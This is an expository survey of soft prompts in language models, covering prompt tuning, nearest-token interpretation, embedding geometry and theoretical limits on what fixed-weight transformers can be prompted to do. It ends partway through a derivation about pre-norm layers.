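# Soft prompts that lie outside the word embeddings of a language model

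## What a soft prompt is and how it differs from words

A soft prompt is a short list of vectors, fitted by gradient descent for a particular purpose, that a language model receives in place of word embeddings. The model's weights do not change. Engineers use soft prompts to adapt one large model to many tasks while training few parameters. Researchers also study them because the fitted vectors usually match no word, yet the model still responds to them in an orderly, useful way. The vectors may express concepts the model already has, or they may work because the model's training did not prepare it for such inputs.

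### How text becomes input

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, which picks out one vector from the embedding table. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that many experiments still use, the table holds 50,257 vectors of 768 numbers each. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues write the lookup as $h_i = E x_i$ in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). $E$ is the table, with one column per token, and $x_i$ is all zeros except for a 1 at the token's number. Multiplying them copies out that token's column.

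The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position draws on the positions before it (this is attention) and updates its own vector. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the latest position by an output matrix $W$, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, write this last step as

$$p(z_{i+1} \mid h_{\le i}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W h_i^{(n)}\big)$$

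where $h_i^{(n)}$ is the last-layer vector at position $i$, and softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are probabilities. In a frozen model every number in $E$, in the layers and in $W$ stays fixed.

The model uses words only to look up their embeddings. After that it does arithmetic on lists of real numbers, which works just as well on 768 numbers that appear nowhere in the table. A hard prompt, made of real tokens, is one choice from a finite (if enormous) set, while a soft prompt can be any point in the space. As Li and Liang point out, this makes continuous vectors strictly more expressive, since they include the real embeddings. It also makes the search easier, because gradient descent needs to make small changes, which are possible with a vector but not with a token like "summarize".

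### Prompt tuning, step by step

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced the simplest way to find such vectors. It needs a frozen model with weights $\theta$, a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs $x$ with desired outputs $y$, and a number of vectors to learn, $L$. The model fixes their width, $d$.

1. Create a matrix $P$ with $L$ rows of $d$ numbers and fill it with starting values. Lester and colleagues tried random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, the embeddings of common tokens, and the embeddings of the task's answer labels.
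2. Take an example from the dataset, look up the embeddings of its input as usual, and put the rows of $P$ in front of them.
3. Run the frozen model on the whole sequence and compute the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired output.
4. Compute how the loss would change with each number in $P$, move those numbers a small step in the direction that lowers it, and leave everything else alone. Then repeat with new examples.

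Lester and colleagues ran 30,000 such updates with 32 examples in each. In one formula, the procedure looks for

$$P^{\star} = \arg\min_{P \in \mathbb{R}^{L \times d}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_{\theta}\big(y_t \mid [P;\, E(x)],\, y_{<t}\big) \Big]$$

where $[P; E(x)]$ is the soft prompt stacked on the embedded input and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the output before token $t$.

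The number of learned parameters is $L \times d$. Five vectors for the largest model in T5, a family of Google text models, contain 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 numbers. The model itself has 11 billion parameters, or about 537,000 for each number in the prompt. The formula uses the embedding table only to embed the input, so it does not constrain the rows of $P$ to stay near real words or specifically push them away.

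Three related methods appear often in the same literature. Li and Liang's prefix-tuning learns vectors for every layer of the model, not only for the input. Textual inversion, which Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) presented in *An Image is Worth One Word*, uses three to five pictures of a subject to learn one new word vector that makes an image generator draw that subject. Hewitt and colleagues add a new vocabulary entry, which they call a neologism, and train only its embedding, inside ordinary sentences such as "Give me a ___ answer", until it stands for a concept like flattery or brevity.

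Prompt tuning became popular through an early result by Lester and colleagues on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks. Small T5 models did clearly worse with a soft prompt than with all their weights retrained, but the gap narrowed as models grew and was gone at 11 billion parameters. At that size, even a single learned vector gave strong results.

The method still works on much newer models. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of public models from before and after reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards correct answers. They froze the earlier model in each pair and trained a soft prompt, usually of 256 vectors, on the later model's responses. The prompt recovered at least 90% of the later model's improvement in 22 of 23 settings in math, coding and multi-step computer tasks. These figures are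 slightly inflated because the team picked the best checkpoint using the same benchmarks it reports. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the prompt raised one frozen model's score from 24.90% to 45.65%, slightly above the 44.05% of its retrained counterpart. For a math model whose vectors each contain 2,880 numbers, a full prompt of 256 vectors has 737,280 numbers. Two vectors (5,760 numbers) recovered about half of the gain, and 32 vectors recovered 90%.

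### Reading a soft prompt by its nearest words

Because learned vectors have the same width as token embeddings, an obvious way to read them is to replace each one with the closest token, a method called nearest-token projection. Papers measure closeness differently. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) uses the token whose embedding has the highest dot product with the learned vector. Lester and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between the two, and *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows either the cosine or the straight-line distance.

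A vocabulary of three tokens in two dimensions shows how much the projection throws away. Let good = (1, 0), bad = (−1, 0) and the = (0, 1), and take three learned vectors:

| Learned vector | Length | Dot product with "good" | with "bad" | with "the" | Cosine with "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.78 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| (6, 5) | 7.81 | 6 | −6 | 5 | 0.77 |
| (0.9, −3) | 3.13 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −3 | 0.29 |

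All three project to "good" under any of the three measures, even though (6, 5) is ten times as long as (0.6, 0.5) and (0.9, −3) points about 113 degrees away from both. Every vector whose first coordinate is positive and larger than its second projects to "good", and these vectors fill an unbounded wedge covering 135 of the 360 degrees. The measures agree here only because the three embeddings have equal length. If "the" were (0, 2), the dot product would assign (0.6, 0.5) to "the", while the cosine and the straight-line distance would still assign it to "good".

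Lester and colleagues found that whole learned prompts made no sense as sentences, but that the five tokens nearest to a single learned vector formed tight groups, such as variants of "technology", or "entirely", "completely" and "totally". Random vectors did not have such neighbors, which the team took as a sign that training produces "word-like" representations. Prompts for a set of yes/no questions, about a fifth of which were on science and nature, often had words like "science" and "engineering" nearby.

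The starting values explain at least some of this. A vector that starts at the embedding of "technology" and stays closer to it than to any other token will have "technologies" as a neighbor, whatever else training changes. Lester and colleagues found that answer labels used as starting values tended to persist through training, but the labels also appeared near vectors with random starts, so initialization cannot explain all of it. How closely the neighbors are related in meaning also depends on the region of the embedding space. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* found that some tokens are surrounded by groups related in meaning, while others are surrounded by groups that share little more than a first letter.

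Zhang and colleagues tested six recent models and saw little hope for reading a soft prompt by its nearest words. In each model, 84% to 100% of the learned vectors were still nearest to their starting token, even though training had turned the vectors far from their original direction in five of the models. For one math prompt, they also measured how far the prompt moved the frozen model's next-token probabilities toward those of the retrained model. The starting values closed 2% of the gap and the trained prompt closed 86.8%, although their nearest words were almost the same. Khashabi and colleagues had already built soft prompts that solve one task while their nearest tokens spell out an unrelated text, which they call waywardness.

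### The "vocabulary manifold"

Papers on soft prompts often describe a learned vector as on or off the "vocabulary manifold". A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up and has the same number of dimensions everywhere, like the surface of a ball. The term is imprecise here, because a vocabulary is a finite set of points, and infinitely many smooth surfaces pass through any such set. It usually refers to the hypothesis that the token embeddings lie close to one smooth, gently curved surface with far fewer dimensions than $d$. If they did, a point on the surface between two words might be a sensible blend of them.

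Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this statistically in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*. For every token in four open models, they counted how many other tokens lie within a radius $r$ of it. On a surface with $k$ dimensions, the count grows roughly as $r^k$, so a plot of its logarithm against the logarithm of $r$ is a straight line with slope $k$. Around the token "#" in GPT-2, for example, the slope is about 53. A significant bend in the line at small radii means that no gently curved manifold fits the neighborhood.

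| Model | Tokens | Tokens that reject the manifold | Median local dimension, smaller radii | Median local dimension, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

The test rejects the hypothesis at only about one token in a thousand, but the hypothesis covers the whole vocabulary, so a few clear exceptions are enough to refute it. The estimated dimension also varies widely between tokens. In Mistral 7B, the middle half of the small-radius estimates ranges from 9 to 220. Robinson and colleagues caution that a pass does not prove the hypothesis holds at that token, and that the test assumes a bound on how sharply the surface bends. They estimated this bound by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. A very crumpled manifold could therefore still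 fit the embeddings, though it would be of little use for blending words.

*Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025), however, takes low dimension estimates as support for the manifold hypothesis, and *Chaos in reason* (2026) infers a "low-dimensional manifold" from a low estimate for one model's table. But a shape can be low-dimensional everywhere without being a manifold. A sheet of paper with a needle stuck through it is an example, because the dimension changes where the two meet. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025) similarly describes one model's embeddings as pieces of differing dimension, none above 14. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) accepts the negative result and makes the weaker assumption that small neighborhoods lie near one or a few smooth surfaces.

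A vector can be off-vocabulary in several ways, so it is safer to specify which. It can point in a direction unlike that of any token, have an unusual length, or sit a small distance from a real embedding. These properties don't always occur together. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) found that the vectors a speech adapter feeds into language models were far from all tokens in direction, but close to normal in length on some models and about 13 times too long on another.

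### Compressed instruction or exploit

One interpretation is that soft prompts are compressed instructions. It goes back to Li and Liang, who started with the idea of optimizing an instruction "as continuous word embeddings" because the right wording is hard to find. If this is correct, some text should do roughly the same job as the vectors, even if it is much longer, and replacing the vectors with an accurate description should produce the same behavior.

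A competing interpretation is that soft prompts exploit inputs on which the model was never trained, so a soft prompt need not have an equivalent in text. Patel and colleagues argue that a transformer receives only the embeddings of real tokens during training, so nothing has shaped its response to the space between them, and that response may change abruptly from one point to the next. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that soft prompts occupy different regions of the space from natural language, and warned that attackers could use them to manipulate deployed models. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) accepts this description but treats it as an advantage, since someone testing for dangerous capabilities wants to use every available means of eliciting them.

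A transformer is a continuous function of its input vectors, so a vector close enough to a word's embedding must act much like that word, even if the model never saw that vector in training. A vector far from every word embedding could still activate a concept that the model learned from words, so distance alone doesn't show that a vector works differently from words.

The two readings are hard to separate in the case of Zhang and colleagues' math prompt. It made the frozen model more likely to write "But" and "Check" and less likely to write "So" and "Thus", which looks very much like the effect of an instruction to check one's work. When the team replaced the soft prompt with that instruction in words, it closed 2.1% of the gap, and a longer version closed 1.6%, compared with 86.8% for the soft prompt. They conclude that a soft prompt "does not learn a message that can be put into words",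 but two wordings tested on one model cannot establish that, since an untried text may work better. Because the weights were frozen, the ability to doubt a result and recheck it must already have been in the model before the soft prompt activated it.

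## What theory says a soft prompt can and cannot do

Theorists have proved that a prompt cannot change how an attention layer with fixed weights divides its attention over the text, but also that the right prompt can make one fixed network compute almost any function. These results seem to conflict mainly because the proofs rest on different assumptions about the network's weights.

### What one vector can do that one token cannot

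Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) began *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* by asking whether a transformer can use the space between token embeddings. Suppose a model always picks its most probable next token, and the prompt is one token long. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V$ prompts, so the model can produce at most $V$ different continuations, although there are $V^N$ possible texts of $N$ tokens. For $V = 10$ and $N = 5$, the model can produce at most 10 of the 100,000 possible texts.

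They then built a transformer in which a single continuous vector reaches all $V^N$ texts. It has one attention layer with two heads (attention calculations that run side by side) and a three-layer MLP, the part of a transformer that processes each position separately. To make it produce the tokens $Y_1, \dots, Y_N$, one feeds it

$$s = \left(\frac{Y_1 - 1}{V}, \dots, \frac{Y_N - 1}{V}\right)$$

With ten tokens in the vocabulary, the vector (0.2, 0.6, 0, 0.9, 0.3) produces tokens 3, 7, 1, 10 and 4, because the network looks up one coordinate at each step. In a second construction, the output depends on the user's input. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^V$ ways to assign an output token to every possible input token, and one vector can specify any of them by listing the output for each input.

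These vectors are lookup tables, and the weights exist only to read them. As Petrov and colleagues point out, trained transformers do not behave like this. Still, they found some of the extra capacity in LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 32,000 tokens. Prompting it with each token in turn gave 24,426 different completions, while adjusting one input vector gave at least 46,812 different ten-token sequences. (Other researchers have since measured the capacity of a single vector directly.)

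### Why a prefix cannot redirect attention

In an attention head, position $i$ gets a score $s_{ij}$ for every position $j$ that it can see. The head turns these scores into shares that add up to 1, and outputs the average of the value vectors $v_j$, weighted by the shares:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}, \qquad t_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

A value vector is a fixed matrix times the vector at that position. Now put one learned vector $p$ in front of the text. The scores between text positions do not change, but the denominator gains a term, $e^{s_{ip}}$. If $a$ is the share of attention that the prefix receives from position $i$, every other share shrinks by the same factor:

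$$A'_{ij} = (1 - a)A_{ij}, \qquad t'_i = a\,v_p + (1 - a)\,t_i$$

If two words have exponentiated scores of 3 and 2, their shares are 0.6 and 0.4. A prefix with an exponentiated score of 5 takes a share of $a = 5/10 = 0.5$, which leaves the words with 0.3 and 0.2. The ratio is still 3 to 2, and no choice of $p$ can make the second word outweigh the first. If the words have values 10 and 0, the output without the prefix is 6. A prefix with a value of 2 changes it to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.

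Because $v_p$ is the same at every position, the prefix moves every output toward the same point, though the share $a$ varies by position. A prefix of $n$ vectors supplies up to $n$ such points and can mix them differently for each input. In the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the mix varied little, since attention over the prefix positions was nearly constant across inputs.

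This derivation is exact for every attention head, given the text vectors that enter its layer. Those vectors are certain to be the same with and without the prompt only in the first layer, so only the first-layer result compares the prompted model directly with the original. The derivation covers prefix-tuning, soft prompts and ordinary prompts of real tokens, as long as the prompt comes before the text. In a model where positions cannot attend to later ones, the vectors of such a prompt don't depend on the text at any layer. A soft prompt placed after the text can attend to it, so the prompt vectors that enter the second layer depend on the text and the argument fails. Whether such prompts are more powerful is an open question.

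Even a prompt in front of the text can change attention in the second layer, because the outputs of the first arrive already shifted. Petrov and colleagues worked this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. If $\mu$ is the prefix's value vector in the first layer, and $H$ is the fixed matrix with which the second layer compares two positions, the new score is, up to a constant factor,

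$$a_i a_j\,\mu^\top H \mu + (1-a_i)a_j\,t_i^\top H \mu + a_i(1-a_j)\,\mu^\top H t_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j$$

The last term is the old score, scaled down. The two middle terms each compare a single text position with $\mu$, so the prefix can make some kinds of words attract more attention in general. But unlike retraining the weights, which can change $H$, the prefix leaves $H$ unchanged, so the layer does not gain a new rule for matching one word with another.

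### Old skills and new ones

If prompts mostly shift outputs toward fixed points, they should be better at selecting a skill the model already has than at adding a new one. Petrov and colleagues tested this on small transformers. They trained a model with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Retraining all the weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but using a one-vector prefix instead gave 0%. With the prefix, the model still attended to the smallest digits first, as it had originally.

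Another small model had learned four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to perform, so the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. A one-vector prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to 90–98%. The head outputs had not indicated which answer the model would give, but with the prefixes added, the outputs for the same inputs formed a separate cluster for each prefix. The prefix seems to select among solutions that the model was already computing in parallel.

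Prefixes could also combine skills. In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, a 12-vector prefix reached 93% on sorting in ascending order and then adding one, a combination absent from training. It reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, which requires counting. That task isn't intrinsically hard. In a four-layer model, LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, reached 92% on it, while a 12-vector prefix with the same number of trainable parameters scored 0%.

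These are toy problems, and a failed training run does not prove that no suitable prefix exists. Petrov and colleagues later became more cautious. In the first version of their paper, from October 2023, they called soft prompts "strictly less expressive" than retraining and wrote that they "cannot" learn tasks that need new attention patterns. In the 2024 version, they changed these phrases to "potentially less expressive" and "may not".

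The experiments support the view that a soft prompt activates abilities the model already has. The attention equation does not settle the question, because it applies equally to a real token and to a vector far from every token, and $v_p$ may be a value that no word would produce.

### Networks that a prompt can program

Less than four months after that first version, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) published what looks like the opposite result in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*. They proved that there is a single attention head with fixed weights that can approximate any continuous function on the surface of a sphere to any precision, given the right prefix. In his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*, Petrov (2025) recalls searching for two functions that no single transformer could be prompted to compute. He kept failing and eventually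 tried to prove the reverse.

The proof avoids the earlier limit because the input attends to the prefix and does not need to change its attention to the rest of the text. Each prefix vector stores a sample point and the value of the target function at that point. The head gives more attention to sample points near the input and outputs the weighted average of their values. Suppose three vectors store $x^2$ at 0, 1 and 2, and attention falls off with distance $D$ from the input as $e^{-2D^2}$. An input of 1.2 then gives them about 4%, 73% and 22% of its attention, and the output is 0.73 × 1 + 0.22 × 4, or about 1.6. The correct answer is 1.44, and more sample points with a sharper falloff would bring the output closer to it.

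For this to work, the weights must keep the input, the sample points and the stored values in separate coordinates, and must stop text positions from attending to one another. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and vectors of any magnitude, but normalization in real models would limit the magnitude. Petrov considers such weights very unlikely to arise from training on real data. The prefixes can also be very long. On a sphere of dimension $m$, where $m$ is at least 8, his bound on the length grows as $\epsilon^{-(10 + 14m + 4m^2)}$ when the permitted error $\epsilon$ shrinks. At $m = 8$ the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by roughly $10^{114}$. He doesn't claim that the bound is tight, so the length actually required may be much smaller.

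An earlier proof, in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023), used a network that in effect stored every possible function and input at a chosen precision, so higher precision required a deeper network. The paper also proved that a single-layer transformer that meets certain conditions cannot reproduce some pairs of examples with any prompt, however long.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, did away with the specially designed weights. Their network has one attention layer with random, untrained weights, and they proved that soft prompts can still make it approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions. The method is again a weighted average over stored sample points. For an input of $q$ numbers, each prompt vector $p_i$ has to satisfy $q + 2$ linear equations:

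$$\widetilde{W} p_i = \begin{bmatrix} x_i / h^2 \\ -\lVert x_i \rVert^2 / 2h^2 + \beta \\ y_i \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $x_i$ is a sample point, $y_i$ is the function's value there, and $h$ sets how quickly attention falls off with distance. The number $\beta$ raises all the prompt's scores so that almost none of the input's attention goes to itself. The matrix $\widetilde{W}$ comes from the network's weights. A solution always exists if its rows are linearly independent, which is true of random Gaussian weights with probability one. This guarantee also needs many more vectors for higher precision. For a function of one variable whose rate of change is bounded, cutting the average squared error by a factor of 100 takes about 1,000 times as many vectors and raises the bound on their magnitude 100-fold.

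An untrained network has no concepts, so these soft prompts cannot be expressing any. The prompt contains the whole target function, and the network only interpolates. Prompts made of real tokens can also program a network. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is a finite transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt of real tokens.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, object that most such proofs choose the weights to suit the result. By their calculation, one construction would need a prompt length of more than $10^{10^{640}}$ to store two short examples. They instead use a counting argument to derive a limit that holds for every transformer. Suppose no vector is longer than $r$, and $L$ bounds how strongly the output reacts to a change in the prompt. Two prompts that are close enough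 together then give the same outputs to within $\epsilon$, so for $n$ prompt vectors of width $d$, at most about $(3Lr/\epsilon)^{dn}$ prompts differ in effect. There are at least $(r/3\epsilon)^{dk}$ possible sets of answers to $k$ one-token inputs. Once this second count exceeds the first, there are sets of answers that no prompt can produce, and the fraction that prompts can produce falls exponentially as $k$ grows.

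The number of arbitrary examples that a prompt can store therefore grows at most in proportion to its length. For example, with $L = 10$ and $r = 100\epsilon$, ten vectors can store the answers to about 22 one-token inputs. Meyer and colleagues also prove that there is a limit that holds however long the prompt is. This is compatible with universality because the universality proofs let the vectors' magnitudes grow without bound as the required precision increases.

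### A prompt as evidence

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, take a different approach and ask what training turns a model into. Suppose the training sequences come from many sources, or tasks, such as coins with different biases. To predict well, a model has to infer from the sequence so far which task it is facing. The ideal predictor is

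$$\xi(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\, d\tau$$

where $\tau$ stands for the task, and $P(\tau \mid x_{<n})$, the posterior, is the probability of each task given everything seen so far. A prompt is extra evidence that comes before the real sequence.

If all coin biases are equally common in training, the ideal predictor's probability of heads after $h$ heads in $n$ flips is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. Say the target is a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt of three tails gives the correct prediction, 0.2, but a single head afterwards raises it to about 0.33. A prompt of 98 flips with 19 heads also gives 0.2, and a head afterwards raises it only to about 0.208. In general, if the target is a single task that training covered, some long enough prompt of real tokens is effectively optimal.

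Prompts may be unable to adapt a model to two kinds of task. One is a task that demands behavior unlike anything in training, which agrees with Petrov and colleagues' experiments. The other is a mixture, such as a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. If a predictor was trained on coins of every bias, no prompt can make it split its probability evenly between exactly those two. A prompt of fifty heads and fifty tails would instead concentrate its probability near a fair coin. There are exceptions, such as when training included tasks in which the prompt acts as a program, but Genewein and colleagues call that construction very artificial.

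Soft prompts do not fit this account, because a vector that matches no token is not evidence for any task. The network still processes the vector, which may put it in an internal state that no token sequence of the same length could produce. To test how much this adds, Genewein and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and an LSTM (an older design that reads a sequence step by step) on flips of random coins. They froze both networks and tuned prefixes of six vectors on sequences of 50 flips. They also tuned prefixes on untrained networks.

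| Network | Target | Soft prompt | Weight tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer and LSTM | One coin, 20% heads | Optimal | Most methods do very well |
| Trained transformer and LSTM | Mixture of two coins | Better than no prompt, not optimal | Optimal with some methods |
| Untrained transformer | Mixture of two coins, or random coins | Close to optimal for 50 flips, then quickly worse | LoRA very effective |
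| Untrained LSTM | The same two targets | Very little effect | Better than the soft prompt |

For the single coin, none of the 64 possible six-flip prompts matched the soft prompt. Prefixes of arbitrary pairs of numbers, which are also outside the vocabulary but go through the network's usual embedding step, fell short of optimal too. The soft prompt may have done better because each of its vectors has 128 free numbers instead of two. For the mixture, even a soft prompt of 25 vectors was not optimal, so the theory's limit held in the trained networks even for inputs that the theory does not cover.

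In the trained transformer, the soft prompt appears to steer a learned inference procedure, and predictions stayed good well beyond the 50 flips used for tuning. The untrained transformer had learned nothing about coins, and its performance collapsed soon after flip 50. The comparison isn't clean because the targets differed, but it suggests that prompts which draw on a learned skill generalize better than prompts which exploit whatever a network happens to compute.

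### Finding the vector and interpreting it

The universality theorems show that a suitable prompt exists. Hsu and Lai calculate theirs from known values of the target function, whereas prompt tuning follows the gradient from an initial prompt and may not reach such a solution. It is also unknown whether ordinary training gives a model the weights the theorems require. Petrov suspects that even the best pretrained models cannot approximate some functions, whatever the prompt. He adds that his prompts completely specify the function, so anyone with that specification could compute the function without the model. Useful prompts also rely on what the weights already store, which the universality proofs leave out.

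These results also give little evidence about whether a vector means anything. The output of Hsu and Lai's network depends on each prompt vector only through the $q + 2$ numbers in the equations above. If the input is one number and the vectors have 768 coordinates, only three combinations of those coordinates matter, and the vector can move in the remaining 765 dimensions without changing the output. Its nearest word could change many times as it moves. A deep language model uses much more of each vector, so it should allow less of this freedom, but how much less depends on the model and has to be measured.

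## Where learned vectors lie relative to word embeddings

Bailey and colleagues first claimed that soft prompts lie apart from text embeddings, and concluded that comparing the two directly may mislead. Interpreting a soft prompt by its nearest words is such a comparison. Later measurements support the claim that they lie apart, but differences in direction and in length affect a model differently.

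### Two kinds of distance

Take a learned vector $p$ of length $m$ and a token embedding $e$ of length $r$, with an angle $\theta$ between them. The straight-line distance mixes the two properties:

$$\lVert p - e \rVert^2 = m^2 + r^2 - 2mr\cos\theta$$

If the lengths are equal, which token is nearest depends only on the angle. If $m$ is much larger than $r$, the angle hardly affects the distance. For example, a vector of length 20 is between 19.6 and 20.4 away from any token of length 0.4, whatever the token's direction. Cosine similarity does not depend on length, so it would still distinguish these tokens.

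Even for ordinary words, the nearest neighbors depend on the measure used. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, looked up the neighbors of "apple" in the text encoder of an image generator. The nearest by cosine similarity were "apples", "fruit", "peach", "pear" and "egg", while the nearest by straight-line distance were an invisible formatting character and fragments such as "altrin" and "heartnews". They conclude that direction carries most of the meaning in that embedding space.

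### Vectors computed from speech

The most detailed measurements so far are of vectors made from speech, rather than task prompts. In *Are All Models Multimodal?*, Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues connected frozen speech encoders to frozen language models. A speech encoder turns a recording into a sequence of vectors, one for each short stretch of audio, or frame. The team put a single trained matrix between the two models, with a normalization step on either side. This adapter converts each frame's vector to the width of the language model's embeddings. The language model receives the results in place of token embeddings and writes a transcript.

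Gradient descent adjusts the adapter here, not the input vectors. The adapter produces new vectors for every recording, whereas a task prompt is one fixed list, so the results may not carry over to task prompts. But the vectors match no word, and the frozen model still uses them well. After training on 960 hours of read English, the best combination got 2.98% of words wrong on clean recordings.

The adapter outputs point in directions far from those of the token embeddings. Their median cosine with the nearest token was between 0.11 and 0.14. For comparison, the team measured the cosine between each of 10,000 real tokens and the nearest other token, and the median was between 0.55 and 0.63, depending on the model.

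Some arithmetic shows how low that is. Gemma 2, one of the Google models in the study, has vectors of 2,304 numbers. Two random directions in that many dimensions have a cosine of around $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$, positive or negative. Among 163,983 such random cosines, the number of tokens the team compared, the largest should be about 0.09. The adapter outputs had medians of 0.120 to 0.135 in this model, so their nearest word was only slightly closer than a random vector's would be. (The estimate is rough because it treats the tokens as independent directions.)

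Token embeddings and speech vectors also form separate groups. Kielian and colleagues found no speech vectors among the ten nearest neighbors of any of the 163,983 tokens, and only 2 of 12,000 speech vectors had a token among their own ten. The team also ranked all 2,304 directions by the tokens' summed squared length along each. The top 64 accounted for 27.9% of the total for tokens but only 5.4% to 7.2% for speech vectors, which were spread almost evenly across the directions. Part of this difference may come from the design, since one matrix can only produce vectors in a subspace of at most 417 or 769 dimensions, depending on the speech encoder. A freely fitted soft prompt has no such restriction.

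The length of the adapter outputs differed between models. On the Gemma models, they were 1.02 to 1.12 times as long as the average token embedding. On Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model, they were 12.74 to 12.87 times as long. The team had started all these adapters at the normal token length, so training caused the difference. A detector that looked for unusual lengths would catch the vectors in Qwen2.5 but miss them in the Gemma models.

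### Vectors fitted directly

The published numbers for ordinary soft prompts are more scattered. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* lists the tokens nearest to a prompt trained to make a model concise. They include "London", a Bengali word for "of individuals" and a Korean word for "became", all with cosines around 0.09. Cosines of about this size would be expected by chance in a model like Gemma 2, so the list probably contains no information about the prompt.

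This is compatible with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that nearly all of their trained vectors stayed nearest to the token they started from, because a vector in a space with thousands of dimensions can move far from its starting token and still be closer to it than to any other. Suppose training turns a vector 78 degrees away from its starting token, which leaves a cosine of about 0.2. Most other tokens are close to 90 degrees away, with cosines below 0.1, so the starting token is still the nearest by a wide margin. The nearest token then indicates where training began, while the vector's effect can depend on all the changes made since. Training also moved the vectors in different directions. In Zhang and colleagues' prompts of 256 vectors, the changes from the starting values had an effective rank (roughly, the number of independent directions they use) of 44 to 157.

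How far a learned vector moves from its starting point also depends on the model. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained a new token to stand for an undesired behavior, such as giving reckless advice, in three frozen models. In each model, the token's embedding started as a copy of the embedding of "thing". It ended far from "thing" in Qwen and Gemma, but in OLMo its cosine similarity to "thing" was still 0.77.

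A vision-language model receives vectors that encode image patches as well as word embeddings. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts for recognizing objects in such a model. When the query omitted the object's name, the learned vectors moved toward those of image patches that showed the object, although their nearest text tokens stayed close to the starting ones. When the query included the name, the learned vectors no longer matched object patches. Apparently, the model could represent the missing concept more easily in visual form than in text. A vector that lies outside the word embeddings may therefore resemble inputs that were common in training, which is a reason not to treat every off-vocabulary direction as an exploit.

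One of the models Kielian and colleagues used, Gemma 3, was trained on images, and nobody has tested whether that helped it process speech. But image training cannot explain all of the speech results, because Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 are text-only models and both transcribed speech from vectors unlike any input they had received.

Vectors can also be useful without training. In *From Noise to Diversity*, Kim, Lee and colleagues appended random vectors to the inputs of reasoning models. They drew each number from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the embedding table, so the vectors were about as long as word embeddings but pointed in random directions. These untrained prompts reached comparable accuracy. Experiments testing whether a trained vector carries learned information should therefore compare it with random vectors of the same length as well as with no prompt.

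### Why a very long vector stops absorbing context

Textual inversion, which learns a new word vector from a few pictures, produces vectors much longer than ordinary token embeddings. In the encoder Kim and colleagues examined, ordinary token embeddings have a length of about 0.4, while learned vectors often exceed 20. The generator reproduces the subject of such a vector well but tends to neglect the rest of the prompt. Asked for a painting of the learned dog wearing a Santa hat, it may draw the dog and leave out the hat and the background.

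The cause lies in how most current transformers combine information. In a pre-norm transformer, each layer normalizes a copy of the vector, computes an update from that copy, and adds the update to the original:

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + F_\ell\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x^{(\ell)})\big)$$

Norm brings every vector to a standard size, so $F_\ell$ receives practically the same input whether $x$ has length 1 or length 100. Its output therefore cannot exceed some fixed length $B_\ell$. If $x$ is longer than that, the layer can turn it by at most

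$$\arcsin\left(\frac{B_\ell}{\lVert x^{(\ell)} \rVert}\right)$$

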